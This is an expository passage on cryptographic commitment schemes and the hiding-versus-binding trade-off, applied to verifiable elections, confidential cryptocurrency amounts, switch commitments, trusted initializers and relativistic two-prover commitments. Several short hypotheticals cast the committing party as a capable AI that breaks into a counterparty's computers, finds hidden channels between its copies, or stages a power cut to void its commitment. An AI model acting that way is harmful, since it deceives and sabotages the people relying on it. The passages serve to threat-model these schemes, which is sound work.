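An invented example shows how much the timing can matter. Suppose an assumption has a 2% chance of failing in any given year. It then has about a 0.04% chance of failing during a one-week election, but a 64% chance of failing within 50 years. With these figures, a designer who can make only one property unconditional would do better to choose hiding.

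These figures hold only if the first person to break the scheme announces it. If there is also a 1% chance that somebody has already broken it in secret, the 50-year figure hardly changes, but the risk to the one-week election rises from 0.04% to about 1%, because a short election only limits the time an attacker has to find a new method and doesn't protect against one the attacker already has.

### Votes that stay secret

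Electronic elections need secret votes and a count that anyone can check. In *SoK*, Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues (2023) survey 25 voting protocols designed for everlasting privacy. They explain that voters publish encrypted votes in nearly all verifiable systems in practical use, including Helios and Belenios. Talliers, who count the votes, hold the secret key. With ElGamal encryption, each published vote is in effect a perfectly binding commitment, so an unbounded adversary with the public record can read it.

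The survey gives reasons why voters might still care 10 or 20 years later whether their votes stay secret. A democracy could fall to a regime that punishes people for having supported its opponents. University staff might not want the president to learn who voted against the appointment.

The fear of exposure can affect the election itself. Moran and Naor pointed out that a coercer doesn't need to break the encryption if the voter thinks somebody might do so later. They cited an estimate by the cryptographer Adi Shamir that the public-key systems of the time would last less than thirty years. Twenty years later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings and said they would move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027. Election organisers can do the same, but it won't protect encrypted votes that somebody has already copied.

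Pedersen commitments remove this risk from the public record. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each vote 1 for yes or 0 for no on a proposal, using the group of eleven numbers with g = 4 and h = 8.

| Voter | Vote | r | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The voters send their votes and random numbers privately to a tallier, who announces two yes votes and a total r of 8. Anyone can multiply the three commitments to get 18 modulo 23, then check that g²h⁸ is also 18. An unbounded observer learns only the total. For example, Ann's commitment, 3, could also be a no vote with r = 10.

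However, a tallier who knows that the discrete logarithm of h is 7 can change the result. To announce one yes vote instead of two, the tallier calculates a new total r of 8 + (2 − 1)/7, which is 5 modulo 11. Since gh⁵ is also 18, the check succeeds and the proposal fails by two votes to one, even though the voters' published commitments have not changed.

Real systems prevent any one tallier from seeing every vote. In Pointcheval's *Efficient Universally-Verifiable Electronic Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, each ballot contains a Pedersen commitment and an ElGamal encryption of the same vote. The server publishes the commitment and keeps the encrypted vote in a secret ballot box. The talliers then combine the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. Voters attach proofs that their votes have the right form, so that nobody can commit to five yes votes at once. The privacy of the public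 record is unconditional, but the soundness of the proofs depends on assumptions similar to the hardness of discrete logarithms.

Moran and Naor's own protocol protects the count even if the voting machine runs malicious code. It uses a technique by Andrew Neff in which the machine has to prove to the voter that it recorded the right vote. The machine commits to part of its proof, the voter gives it a random challenge, and the machine responds. A machine that recorded the wrong vote can pass only if it guesses the challenge before it commits. If it could break binding, it could wait for the challenge and then change what it had committed to. Binding therefore has to hold while the voter is in the booth, and again while officials establish the total.

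Most protocols in the survey aim only for "practical" everlasting privacy, which protects voters against someone who has all the public data but did not monitor the whole network. *Practical Everlasting Privacy* reports automated proofs of this property for a version of Helios with Pedersen commitments and for a protocol by Moran and Naor. In Pointcheval's system, a thief who copies the secret ballot box today could read the votes once discrete logarithms become easy to compute.

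Spreading trust among several talliers reduces this danger. Haines and colleagues found one efficient approach that keeps votes secret forever even from a limited number of dishonest talliers, but it works only for simple ballots, such as choosing one candidate. When voters rank the candidates, all the promising protocols require them to trust every tallier or every election authority. Haines and colleagues also found that nobody had yet built a complete, deployable system from their preferred approach, in which each public ballot carries the voter's identity but an unbounded reader still cannot learn the vote. Belenios was ready to use, but its everlasting privacy depends on publishing ballots anonymously.

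### Why a public count conflicts with unconditional privacy

An election is universally verifiable if anyone can check the result against the public record. Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues proved in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* that such an election cannot also have unconditional privacy if voters have no private channel to the authorities, the record shows who voted, and registered voters are free to stay at home.

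The proof is a simple attack. Suppose the record has entries for Ann, Ben and Cleo, and the result is two yes votes and one no. An unbounded attacker deletes Cleo's entry. The remaining entries form a valid record of an election in which Cleo did not vote, so some result must pass the public check. The attacker searches for that result and finds one yes and one no, which means Cleo voted yes.

If the check required an entry from every registered voter, the shortened record would be invalid and the attack would fail. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues left open whether a scheme with both properties exists in that case. They considered the requirement unrealistic because any registered voter could block the election by not voting.

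Their definition of universal verifiability allows only one result to pass the check for any given record, even if the cheat is unbounded. Pedersen voting does not meet this definition. If the snoop deletes Cleo's 9, the other two commitments multiply to 2, and totals of zero, one and two yes votes all have valid openings. The snoop cannot tell which total is right, and the tallier can only because Ann and Ben sent their votes and random numbers over a private channel. The theorem also excludes private channels.

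*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, attributes conflicts of this kind to definitions that are too strong and argues that a system can balance secrecy and verifiability without sacrificing either. That is reasonable if everyone's computing power is limited. Against an unbounded adversary, the Pedersen system works only because its guarantee for the count is weaker.

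Chevallier-Mames and colleagues thought unconditional privacy important, perhaps essential, for national elections. For company board elections they worried more about vote buying, because a shareholder with 40% of the votes might need to buy only another 10%. The larger shareholders' choices are often obvious from the result anyway.

### Payments with hidden amounts

A cryptocurrency records payments on a ledger that anyone can copy. Monero has used Pedersen commitments to hide the amounts since 2017, and Zcash uses these commitments to check that its private payments balance.

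Suppose Alice owns a coin of 7 units, which appears on the ledger as the commitment 4. She pays Bob 3 units and keeps 4 units, so she creates two new commitments, 12 for his coin and 8 for hers. Their product modulo 23 is 4, the same as the old commitment, so anyone can check that the new coins add up to the old one, but only Alice and Bob know any of the amounts.

The check alone is not enough because amounts wrap round at 11. Alice could split her 7 units into 8 and 10, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. Real systems therefore also require a range proof, which shows that each amount is below a limit such as 2⁶⁴ without revealing the amount. In a group with about 2²⁵⁶ members, the sum of a few such amounts is far too small to wrap round.

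Now suppose Bob learns the discrete logarithm of h. His coin, 12, contains 3 units, but he can also open it as 9 units with r = 1. He splits it into the commitments 8, containing 4 units with r = 2, and 13, containing 5 units with r = 10. Since 8 × 13 = 104, which is 12 modulo 23, the ledger balances even though Bob has created 6 units. Range proofs do not stop him, because 4 and 5 are both within the allowed range and he knows valid openings for both commitments.

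With ElGamal commitments Bob couldn't do this, because his coin would have only one possible value. But anyone who learned the discrete logarithm of h could compute gᵐ for every payment ever made with that h, where m is the amount. If m is below 2⁶⁴, Shanks's method then finds it in about 2³² (four billion) steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Thousands of people already have copies of the ledger, so nobody could withdraw the old data.

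Perfectly hiding commitments are the natural choice for a ledger that lasts forever, as long as users also protect their random numbers. The main argument for perfectly binding commitments is that counterfeiting threatens the whole currency. Tim Ruffing and Giulio Malavolta made this argument in 2017, but noted that perfectly binding commitments require less efficient range proofs. As a compromise, they proposed "switch commitments", which can later be switched to bind an unbounded adversary. Even with perfectly binding commitments to the amounts, the accompanying proofs would also have to withstand an unbounded adversary, and so would the signatures that stop people from spending each other's coins.

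Zcash's developers were working on this before the warnings of December 2026. Hopwood and Grigg drafted a change to the network's rules in March 2025 (*Quantum resilience*, 2025). After the warnings, Grigera Naón reported that investors were favoring Zcash for its head start while Bitcoin's price fell (*As Bitcoin stumbles, Zcash surges 27% as it accelerates a quantum-resistant upgrade*, 2026).

Neither Zcash nor Monero had completed an upgrade by 8 December, however, according to EconoTimes' *Monero and Zcash Outline Quantum Plans as Bitcoin Developers Prepare Proposals* (2026). Monero's roadmap begins with FCMP++ and Carrot, two changes that still use classical cryptography. It then adds a new type of address, Jamtis, to provide privacy against quantum computers. These plans put privacy first, but quantum-safe privacy does not prevent counterfeiting. Preventing it would also require commitments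 and proofs that do not depend on discrete logarithms.

### Which failure is worse?

The two failures differ in what people can notice and what they can repair.

| | Binding fails | Hiding fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | None in the commitments; other evidence may contradict the result | None, unless the attacker uses or publishes the secrets |
| Repair | Rerun the election, or replace the currency's commitments | None for data that somebody has copied |
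| Who is harmed | Everyone who relies on the count or holds the currency | The people whose votes or payments become known |
| Past records | Accepted results stand, but unspent coins are at risk | Every stored record is at risk |

A false opening passes the same check as a true one, so only evidence from outside the scheme can expose it. In an election, this could be a count of paper ballots. Zcash has a partial check, because the amounts entering and leaving its private pools are public. If more coins leave a pool than entered it, somebody must have counterfeited some.

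Zcash has already had to rely on this kind of evidence. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind it, found a flaw in its proof system that would have let an attacker counterfeit unlimited private coins. The company fixed the flaw in October 2018 and disclosed it in February 2019. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but the pool's balance could not rule out counterfeits that had stayed inside or replaced genuine coins that their owners had lost. Monero has no public pool to compare against, so counterfeiting there would be even harder to detect.

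If Bob forges Alice's signature and spends her coins, she can see that they are gone. Creating new coins is harder to notice, because it takes a little value from every holder through inflation without removing anyone's coins.

Even after someone detects counterfeiting, the repair can hurt honest users. Developers can move everyone to new commitments and stop accepting the old coins after a deadline, but they cannot tell which old coins are counterfeit. Honest users who miss the deadline lose their money, even if they bought coins expecting to be able to spend them decades later. *What is Zcash trying to be?*, a post on the project's forum, quotes a developer called daira, who saw a significant chance that within three years the project would have to decide whether to disable some older private coins. The post also quotes an objection from ValarDragon, who feared lasting criticism that "one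 day people decided to just remove it".

An election is easier to repair in principle, because the voters can vote again. But they must first discover the fraud, and by then the wrong government may have been in power for years. A leak of old votes can expose individual voters to punishment, and a new election cannot make those votes secret again. Because that harm is permanent and binding matters only for a short period, there is a good case for perfect hiding in elections, provided that independent evidence such as paper ballots also protects the count.

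### Commitments that stay unopened

The timing argument is much weaker for payments. A coin on the ledger is a commitment its owner has not yet spent. If Alice receives a coin in 2026 and spends it in 2046, binding has to hold for all twenty years. At the hypothetical rate of 2% a year, the chance of a failure is 33%. Although the payment that created the coin finished in minutes, a failure of binding would let Alice change the amount in it for as long as the network accepts the old commitment.

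The same problem affects any value that someone seals for a long time. Suppose Alice commits to a prediction in 2026 and promises to open it in 2056. If she uses a Pedersen commitment and the discrete logarithm of h becomes known in 2040, she can wait to see what happens and then open the commitment to the right answer. With an ElGamal commitment, Bob could read her prediction in 2040, but she could not change it. The commitment needs to stay both hiding and binding for all thirty years, so timing gives no reason to prefer one scheme over the other. The choice depends on whether an early leak or a faked prediction would do more harm.

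Disputes over an election can also continue after voting ends. US federal law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and a court may need to examine them during that time. If binding fails before the court has finished, a losing candidate could produce a second opening as valid as the official one. Officials can guard against this by publishing the original opening on election night, in enough places that nobody can later dispute what it was.

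Bob can do nothing similar for Alice's sealed prediction, because he has no opening to publish. He can ask her to replace the commitment with a stronger one and prove that both contain the same prediction, but he has to ask before anyone breaks the old scheme. If Alice already knows the discrete logarithm of h, she can put a different prediction in the new commitment and still give him a proof he will accept.

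## Can one scheme switch sides, or two be combined?

Choosing Pedersen or ElGamal fixes in advance which property will be unconditional. Other schemes can postpone that choice or make it depend on something other than the formula. In a dual-mode commitment, for example, the formula stays the same, and the public key determines whether the commitment is perfectly hiding or perfectly binding.

### One formula, two kinds of key

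Groth and Sahai (2007), in *Efficient Non-interactive Proof Systems for Bilinear Groups*, describe dual-mode commitments for several types of group. One version works with the powers of 4 modulo 23, where g = 4 and h = 8. The public key contains two more members of the group, u and v. To commit to a number m, Alice draws a random r and sends the pair

(gʳuᵐ, hʳvᵐ)

Whoever makes the key calculates u as a power of g and v as a power of h. The key is hiding if the two exponents are equal and binding if they differ. The table shows what happens when Alice commits to 3 with r = 4.

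| | Hiding key | Binding key |
|---|---|---|
| u | 18 = g³ | 18 = g³ |
| v | 6 = h³ | 16 = h⁵ |
| Alice's commitment | (16, 18) | (16, 4) |
| What an unbounded Bob can work out, modulo 11 | r + 3m = 2, from both numbers | r + 3m = 2 and r + 5m = 8 |

With the hiding key, Bob gets the same equation twice, so all eleven values of m remain possible. For example, m = 9 with r = 8 also gives (16, 18). An unbounded Alice can find the exponent 3 and open her commitment to any of these values. With the binding key, Bob subtracts one equation from the other and gets 2m = 6, so m must be 3 and Alice cannot open the commitment to any other value.

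An unbounded party can tell which kind of key it has by computing the exponents. Anyone else would have to solve the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, whose hardness ElGamal's hiding also depends on.

Efficient programs cannot tell the two kinds of key apart, so the scheme is also computationally binding under hiding keys and computationally hiding under binding keys. If an efficient program could open a commitment to two different values under hiding keys, running it would reveal which kind of key it was given, because it would always fail under binding keys, where no second opening exists. An efficient program that could read committed values under binding keys would also distinguish the keys, because it could do no better than guess under hiding keys.

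Damgård and Nielsen built an earlier version, which they called mixed commitments, from the Paillier encryption system. In its simplest form, Alice commits to a value m by choosing a random number r and sending Kᵐrᴺ modulo N², where N is a product of two large primes and K is the key. If K is the Nth power of some number t, the commitment is the Nth power of tᵐr. Any other value m′ gives the same commitment when the random number is tᵐ⁻ᵐ′r, so the commitment is perfectly hiding. Almost every other K makes it perfectly binding.

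Damgård and Nielsen wanted both kinds of key for a security proof that covers commitments run alongside any number of other protocols. The proof requires an imaginary participant who can change an honest committer's value and read a dishonest committer's value, and no single key allows both. They therefore had the parties generate part of the key afresh for each commitment, so that the imaginary participant could steer each key towards the kind it needed without anyone noticing.

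In practice, this resemblance is a problem for Alice because she can't tell whether she has unconditional protection. Bob could prove that the key is a hiding key by revealing the exponent 3, but Alice could then use it to equivocate, so he would need a zero-knowledge proof instead.

Hashing a public phrase to get u and v avoids having to trust anyone, but their exponents will almost never match, so the key is practically always binding. With Groth and Sahai's formula for committing to a group member x, the same method would practically always give a hiding key. Alice draws two random numbers, r and t, and sends (gʳuᵗ, hʳvᵗx). If the exponents match, this is ElGamal and perfectly binding. If they differ, the random part is equally likely to be any of the 121 pairs, so the commitment hides x perfectly.

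### A statement in place of a key

A dual-mode scheme hides or binds depending on whether the statement "u and v have matching exponents" is true. Instance-dependent commitments extend this to other statements, including ones that somebody wants to prove.

*Unconditional Relationships within Zero Knowledge* (Ong, 2007) gives an example with two graphs, G₀ and G₁, which are networks of points joined by links. The statement is that the graphs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one produces the other. To commit to 0, Alice randomly relabels the points of G₀ and sends Bob the result. To commit to 1, she does the same with G₁. She opens the commitment by revealing the bit and the relabelling.

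If the graphs are isomorphic, every relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the commitment is perfectly hiding. If they are not, no graph is a copy of both, so the commitment is perfectly binding. For example, suppose G₀ is a chain of four points and G₁ is a star, with one point joined to three others. If Bob receives a graph in which one point has three links, he knows Alice committed to 1.

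Neither binding nor hiding depends on a hardness assumption here, but any given pair of graphs provides only one of them, so the scheme is no use for flipping a coin. Alice can switch her call if the graphs are isomorphic and she knows how to relabel one as the other, and an unbounded Bob can read her call if they are not isomorphic.

A zero-knowledge proof, however, doesn't need both properties at once. It needs hiding when the statement is true, to protect the prover's secret, and binding when the statement is false, so that the verifier can catch a cheating prover. Ong credits this observation to Itoh, Ohta and Shizuya, and also proves the converse. If any class of statements has evidence that is quick to check and zero-knowledge proofs that protect both parties unconditionally, it also has commitments that are statistically hiding when the statement is true and statistically binding when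 it is false. Ong's result does not rely on any unproven assumption.

### Changing the rules for old commitments

Replacing a dual-mode key affects only new commitments. To protect coins already on a currency's ledger, *Switch Commitments* (Ruffing and Malavolta, 2017) proposes commitments that people can check one way now and a stricter way later.

Alice publishes an ElGamal commitment, (gʳ, gᵐhʳ). For now the network checks only the second number, which is a Pedersen commitment, so she can use the shorter range proofs designed for Pedersen. If discrete logarithms start to look weak, the network sets a deadline, after which anyone who spends an old coin has to prove its amount against both numbers.

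Alice might try to prepare for the switch by publishing two numbers that don't match, such as (4, 12). The 12 opens to 3 with r = 5, so the coin passes today's check as 3 units. But 4 is g¹, so the full check requires r = 1, which opens the 12 to 9 instead, and she could spend 9 units after the deadline.

Ruffing (2019), in *Cryptography for Bitcoin and Friends*, proves that Alice cannot do this if her computing power is limited when she makes the commitment, even if it is unlimited afterwards. He calls this property "everlastingly binding". To turn m into m′, she has to publish g to the power r′, where

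r′ = r + (m − m′)/a

and a is the discrete logarithm of h. She can calculate this power if she has g^(1/a), but finding g^(1/a) from g and gᵃ is as hard as the computational Diffie-Hellman problem, finding gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ. The proof has to guess m′, so its guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of amounts allowed. For amounts below 2⁶⁴, a group whose size is about 64 bits longer would make up for the loss.

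The switch has to happen before anyone learns a. If Alice secretly knows a while the weaker check is still in use, she can create coins like (4, 12), which the full check will later accept as 9 units.

In this version coins never expire, because an owner who misses the deadline can still spend a coin by supplying the longer proof. But gʳ is on the ledger from the first day, so Alice gives up perfect hiding even if the switch never happens.

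### Keeping the extra number back

Ruffing's "opt-in" version, based on an idea from Pieter Wuille, keeps gʳ off the ledger. Alice publishes a single number,

C = gᵐhˢ, where s = r + H(gᵐhʳ, gʳ)

and H is a hash function. Before the deadline, C works as an ordinary Pedersen commitment with random number s. Afterwards, an owner can reveal the ElGamal pair inside the hash, and anyone can check that it produces C.

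If Alice moves her coin to a quantum-safe commitment before the deadline, she never reveals the pair, and a quantum computer cannot work out the amount from C. If she misses the deadline, she can either leave the coin unspent and keep its amount hidden, or reveal the pair to spend it, which exposes the amount to anyone who can compute discrete logarithms. She can put off this choice indefinitely. Ruffing suggests that she might eventually avoid it with a quantum-safe zero-knowledge proof that the old and new commitments contain the same amount. The proof would have to cover a hash calculation, which could take a lot of computation, but only the few coins left behind would need one.

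According to Ruffing's theorem, this version also binds an Alice who gains unlimited computing power after committing. This can be true only if the number of hashes she can compute stays limited. C is one of q members of the group, and each amount has q possible values of r, so C has on average one full opening for every allowed amount. An unbounded Alice can find these openings. In a group of the usual size, finding one for a particular false amount would take about 2²⁵⁶ hashes, so being able to compute discrete logarithms would not be enough.

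C is not perfectly hiding either. If H behaves like a random table, about 37% of amounts have no full opening for a given C, and an unbounded Bob can rule them out. The opt-in version thus has neither unconditional property. In return, once discrete logarithms become easy to compute, both hiding and binding can depend on the hash function instead, as long as the owner does not reveal the pair.

Ruffing suggested the idea to the developers of Mimblewimble, a design for private cryptocurrencies, in *switch commitments (again)* on their team mailing list. Grin, a currency built on that design, has used this approach. Its *Add switch commitment documentation* records that Grin's developers removed a separate switch commitment hash and moved the switch commitment into the random number of the Pedersen commitment.

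Alice's sealed prediction for 2056 doesn't need any of this. Nobody has to add predictions together, so she could hash hers with a long random number.

### Committing twice, or splitting the value

Alice can also commit to the same value under both a perfectly hiding scheme and a perfectly binding scheme. If she has to open both, the pair is perfectly binding and computationally hiding, just like the binding scheme on its own.

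Alternatively, she can split the value into two random shares. To commit to 3, she might draw 9 at random and make the other share 5, since 9 + 5 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. She commits to 9 with Pedersen, using r = 1, and sends 12. She commits to 5 with ElGamal. An unbounded Bob can read the 5, but the 12 could be a commitment to any number, so he learns nothing about the total. But if Alice finds the discrete logarithm of h, she can open the 12 to 2 with r = 2 and change the total to 7. The combined scheme is therefore perfectly hiding and computationally binding.

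Damgård and Nielsen use both methods. Their public values include one extra key of each kind, so the committer can choose, for each commitment, which property is perfect.

Neither method escapes the impossibility theorem, because two commitments sent together still count as one scheme. In the earlier example with five messages, δ was 1/4 and an honest committer could switch three times in four. Suppose Alice uses that scheme twice, committing either to the same bit both times or to two random bits whose sum is odd if her value is 1 and even if it is 0.

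| | Used once | Same bit twice | Two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 1/4 | 7/16 | 1/16 |
| Chance that Alice can switch | 3/4 | 9/16 | 15/16 |

When Alice commits to the same bit twice, Bob learns it if either message reveals it, and Alice can switch it only if she can change what both messages open to. When she commits to two shares of the bit instead, Bob learns it only if both messages reveal their shares, and Alice can switch it if she can change either share. The two figures add up to 1 in every column, so any gain for one party is an equal loss for the other.

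### Relying on two assumptions

Combining schemes helps with the computational property because the schemes can depend on different assumptions. How to combine them depends on which property is computational.

To make binding more robust, Alice should commit to the same value twice, for example with Pedersen's scheme and with Halevi and Micali's hash-based scheme. Both hide the value unconditionally, and so does the pair if she uses independent randomness for each. To open both commitments to a different value, she would need both the discrete logarithm of h in Pedersen's scheme and a collision in the hash function.

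If Alice wants to strengthen hiding, she should split the value into two shares and commit to one with ElGamal and the other with Naor's scheme. Both schemes are binding even if she is unbounded, except for the tiny chance that Bob's random string in Naor's scheme lets her open her commitment in two ways. To read the value, Bob would have to break both the Diffie-Hellman assumption and the pseudorandom generator. She should not commit to the whole value under each scheme, because Bob could then read it by breaking either one.

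At the hypothetical failure rate of 2% a year, a single assumption has a 45% chance of failing during the thirty years that Alice's prediction stays sealed. If failures were independent, the chance of two assumptions both failing would be 21%.

The two problems are not fully independent, since an AI that finds new attacks on one may find them on the other. But Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms without finding hash collisions, so the hash-based commitment would still bind Alice. If the break became public, Bob could ask her to replace the Pedersen commitment while the hash-based one still held. This would be harder in a currency, because hash-based commitments do not let the network add hidden amounts and check that a payment balances.

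## Can physics or a third party give both properties?

No matter how Alice and Bob combine their schemes, an unbounded adversary can break one of the two properties. To get both, they have to drop a premise of the impossibility proof. They can bring in a third party, split Alice into two agents who cannot talk to each other, or rely on a physical limit such as noise or limited memory. Each option replaces an assumption about what the adversary can compute with one about what it can find out or build. If the adversary is a far stronger AI, the new assumption may or may not be safer.

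### A helper with two envelopes

Rivest calls the third person, Ted, a "trusted initializer". Ted hands out random numbers before Alice chooses her value, then takes no further part. In a simple version of the scheme, all arithmetic is modulo a prime q, here 101. Ted draws two random numbers, a and b, which define the line y = ax + b, and gives them to Alice. He gives Bob one random point on the line. Suppose a = 37, b = 20 and Bob's point has x = 5. Since 37 × 5 + 20 = 205, which is 3 modulo 101, Bob's point is (5, 3).

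To commit to a value m, Alice sends m + a. For m = 12, she sends 49. She opens the commitment by revealing m, a and b, and Bob checks that m + a equals the number she sent and that the line passes through his point.

Bob cannot work out m from the 49. For each of the 101 possible slopes, exactly one line passes through (5, 3), and he has no reason to prefer any of them. If m were 40, for example, the slope would be 9 and b would be 59, and that line also passes through his point. All 101 values of m remain equally likely, so the scheme is perfectly hiding.

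Now suppose Alice wants to open the commitment to 13. She has to claim that the slope was 36, and she needs a new b′ for which the false line still passes through Bob's point:

36x + b′ = 37x + 20, so b′ = 20 + x

Every possible x requires a different b′, and Alice knows nothing about Bob's x, so she can only guess, and she succeeds with probability 1/101. The same holds for any false value, because two lines with different slopes cross at exactly one x. In general her chance is 1/q however much computing power she has, and with a prime q just above 2¹²⁸ it is less than 2⁻¹²⁸.

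Blundo and colleagues proved that Alice's chance can never be zero and constructed schemes that reach the lowest possible chance. Some chance remains because perfect hiding means that, whatever private data Bob holds, he would accept some opening of Alice's message to each value. If she guesses his data correctly, she can find that opening.

In Rivest's own version, Alice sends am + b, the height of the line at her value, and the slope a is never 0. The line therefore has the same height as Bob's point only at that point, so Bob learns whether m equals his x. Because of this leak, Rivest is not quite right when he states in his proof that every value remains equally likely. The leak is tiny when q is large, and sending m + a instead removes it.

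Alice needs a new line for each commitment, just as she needs a new r for each Pedersen commitment, so Ted must supply enough numbers for every commitment they will ever make. In 2011 Winkler, Tomamichel, Hengl and Renner proved that Alice and Bob cannot turn a fixed supply of unconditional commitments into a larger one, even with quantum messages.

Ted could be a person with dice and two envelopes, and he never learns Alice's value. But the scheme gives Alice and Bob each a secret that the other must not see. If Alice is an AI that is good at breaking into computers, Bob's point is an obvious target, and he has to protect it until she opens the commitment, which is thirty years for her sealed prediction. Bob can keep the point on paper in a safe, which is much easier to reason about than the hardness of discrete logarithms, but Alice could also try to get it from Ted, who has seen it.

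In *Universally Composable Committed Oblivious Transfer With A Trusted Initializer*, Pinto, David and colleagues note that this model always assumes an honest initializer. They suggest cutting him off from both parties while the protocol runs, and combining data from several initializers in case one is corrupt. Rivest describes how to do this with four initializers. Alice splits her value, 12, into four shares by drawing a random number, say 30, and calculating 12 + 30i modulo 101 for i = 1 to 4. The shares are 42, 72, 1 and 31, and she commits to each using a different initializer's numbers.

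If one helper secretly works for Bob, Bob learns one share, which could belong to any value. If another works for Alice, she can change one share, but the other three still lie on a line, so Bob can discard the one that doesn't. This protection depends on the helpers failing separately. If all four store their shares on the same kind of computer, one software flaw could compromise them all, and a capable AI might find such a flaw.

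### Two agents who cannot talk

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed a different way out in the late 1980s. Alice consists of two agents, who plan together and then separate. Fehr and Fillinger, in *Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks*, describe a simple scheme of this type. The agents share a random n-bit string r, and Alice commits to a bit b as follows:

1. Bob sends a random n-bit string a to the first agent.
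2. The first agent replies with r ⊕ ab, which is r if b is 0 and r ⊕ a if b is 1.
3. To open the commitment, the second agent sends Bob b and r, and he checks them against the reply.

Suppose n = 4, a is 1011 and r is 0110. The first agent replies with 0110 to commit to 0, or with 1101 to commit to 1. Bob does not know r, so either reply looks like a random string to him, and the scheme is perfectly hiding.

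Say the reply was 1101. The second agent can open it to 1 by sending 0110, or to 0 by sending 1101. These two strings differ by 1011, which is a. An agent who knew both would therefore know a, but Bob sent a only to the first agent.

Whatever the agents plan, the second one must have a string y₀ ready for opening to 0 and a string y₁ ready for opening to 1. Both can pass Bob's check only if y₀ ⊕ y₁ equals a, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance of opening to 0 and the chance of opening to 1 therefore add up to at most 1 + 2⁻ⁿ. The sum is already 1 for an honest Alice, so cheating adds at most 2⁻ⁿ.

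The impossibility proof does not apply here because it relies on Alice being able to search for a second opening that fits everything she has seen. The second agent has not seen *a* and has no information from which to compute it.

If Alice is an AI, her two agents might be copies of one model with the same weights, instructions and random numbers, so each could predict exactly how the other would respond to any message. This would defeat an interrogation that relied on two suspects contradicting each other, but it does not affect the commitment. Honest agents already share r, and the calculation above allows dishonest ones to share any plan. The second copy can work out the first's reply to each of the 2ⁿ possible strings, but it doesn't know which string Bob sent.

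The copies could cheat if they could predict Bob's string, for instance because his random number generator was faulty, or if they found some way to communicate. Bob would struggle to rule out communication by inspecting cables and walls, especially if the copies were much better than he is at finding hidden channels.

### Using the speed of light

In 1999 Adrian Kent proposed using the speed of light to keep Alice's agents from communicating in time to cheat. Bob also sends out two agents, far apart, and each deals with one of Alice's. Alice's second agent has to answer before light could have carried the value a from the first site. Bob has to trust his own clocks and know his own agents' positions, but he does not need to inspect Alice's machines or know exactly where they are.

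The drawback is that binding soon expires. *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment* (Verbanis, Martin and colleagues, 2016) gives a limit of 21 milliseconds for single-round protocols with all the agents on Earth. For the commitment to last longer, the agents have to keep exchanging messages, as *On the Composition of Two-Prover Commitments, and Applications to Multi-Round Relativistic Commitments* (2015) explains, and it remains binding as long as they do.

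Each new round commits Alice to the secret string from the round before. In the first round, her first agent masks the bit with a secret string a₁. Before news of that round can arrive, Bob's second agent sends Alice's second agent a random string x₂, and receives

y₂ = (x₂ · a₁) ⊕ a₂

where the dot is multiplication in a finite field and a₂ is another secret string that Alice's agents share. The next round, back at the first site, commits her to a₂ in the same way, and so on. At the end, one agent reveals the last secret string. Bob uses it to calculate the one before, works his way back to a₁, and finally checks the bit.

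An earlier experiment between Geneva and Bern had lasted 2 milliseconds, with six rounds. The security proof available at the time gave a bound on cheating of about 2 to the power −n/2^(m−1) for m + 1 rounds. With 128-bit strings, this rises to one half after only nine rounds. Two later proofs showed that the risk grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. One of them gives the bound

ε ≤ m × 2^((3−n)/2)

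Verbanis and colleagues used this bound to plan a 24-hour commitment in the Geneva area. Bob's agents were 7 kilometres apart, a distance that light covers in 23.3 microseconds. A new round began about every 17 microseconds, alternating between the sites, and Alice's agents had 3 microseconds to answer. After 5 billion rounds, the bound on Alice's chance of cheating was still below one in a billion. An ordinary computer then took 72 hours to check the opening, though the team estimated that special hardware could do it in about 90 minutes.

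The team also calculated what longer commitments would need. Moving the sites further apart reduces the amount of data because it leaves more time between rounds.

| Distance between Bob's agents | Duration | Bound on cheating | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km (the experiment) | 24 hours | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 162 GB |
| 7 km | 1 year | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 59,362 GB |
| 10,000 km | 24 hours | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.2 GB |
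| 10,000 km | 1 year | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 81 GB |

At 10,000 kilometres, Alice's thirty-year prediction would take about 2,400 GB of data, a trivial amount. Keeping the exchange going for thirty years without a break is much harder. If Alice's agents miss a deadline, they have time to communicate with each other, so Bob has to treat the commitment as void. An AI that regrets its prediction can't change it, but it can void the commitment by deliberately interrupting the exchange, for example with a staged power cut.

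A more capable Alice might also attack Bob's equipment. She could shift his clocks with fake GPS signals, so the Geneva team suggested using local clocks synchronised in advance. In the experiment, Bob's agents stored all their random strings beforehand, and Alice's agents could cheat at will if they got a copy of them. Bob could reduce this risk by having his agents at each site draw their strings at the last moment. If the AI is the receiver instead, Alice only has to keep her agents' shared strings secret, since they mask each reply with a string that Bob has never seen.

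*Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) builds zero-knowledge proofs on a version of the two-agent commitment that can hold any number in a finite field. Bob sends x, and the first agent multiplies it by the committed number and adds the shared key. This is again the equation of a line, with the committed number as the slope.

### Agents with better than ordinary coordination

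The bounds behind the 24-hour experiment cover only classical attacks. Sharing entangled particles does not let agents send each other messages, but it can let them coordinate better than any plan made in advance would allow.

For each position in Bob's string, the agents in effect play a small game. The first agent receives a random bit a, the second receives a random bit b, and they win if they answer with bits x and y such that x ⊕ y = ab. Classical agents, who share only a plan, win at most 75% of the time, while entangled agents can win about 85% of the time. According to *Two-Prover Bit-Commitments* (Fillinger, 2019), if Bob insists on a perfect match, the scheme still binds entangled agents, though with a weaker guarantee. If he accepts a match in 85% of the positions, perhaps to allow for unreliable equipment, it binds classical agents but not entangled ones.

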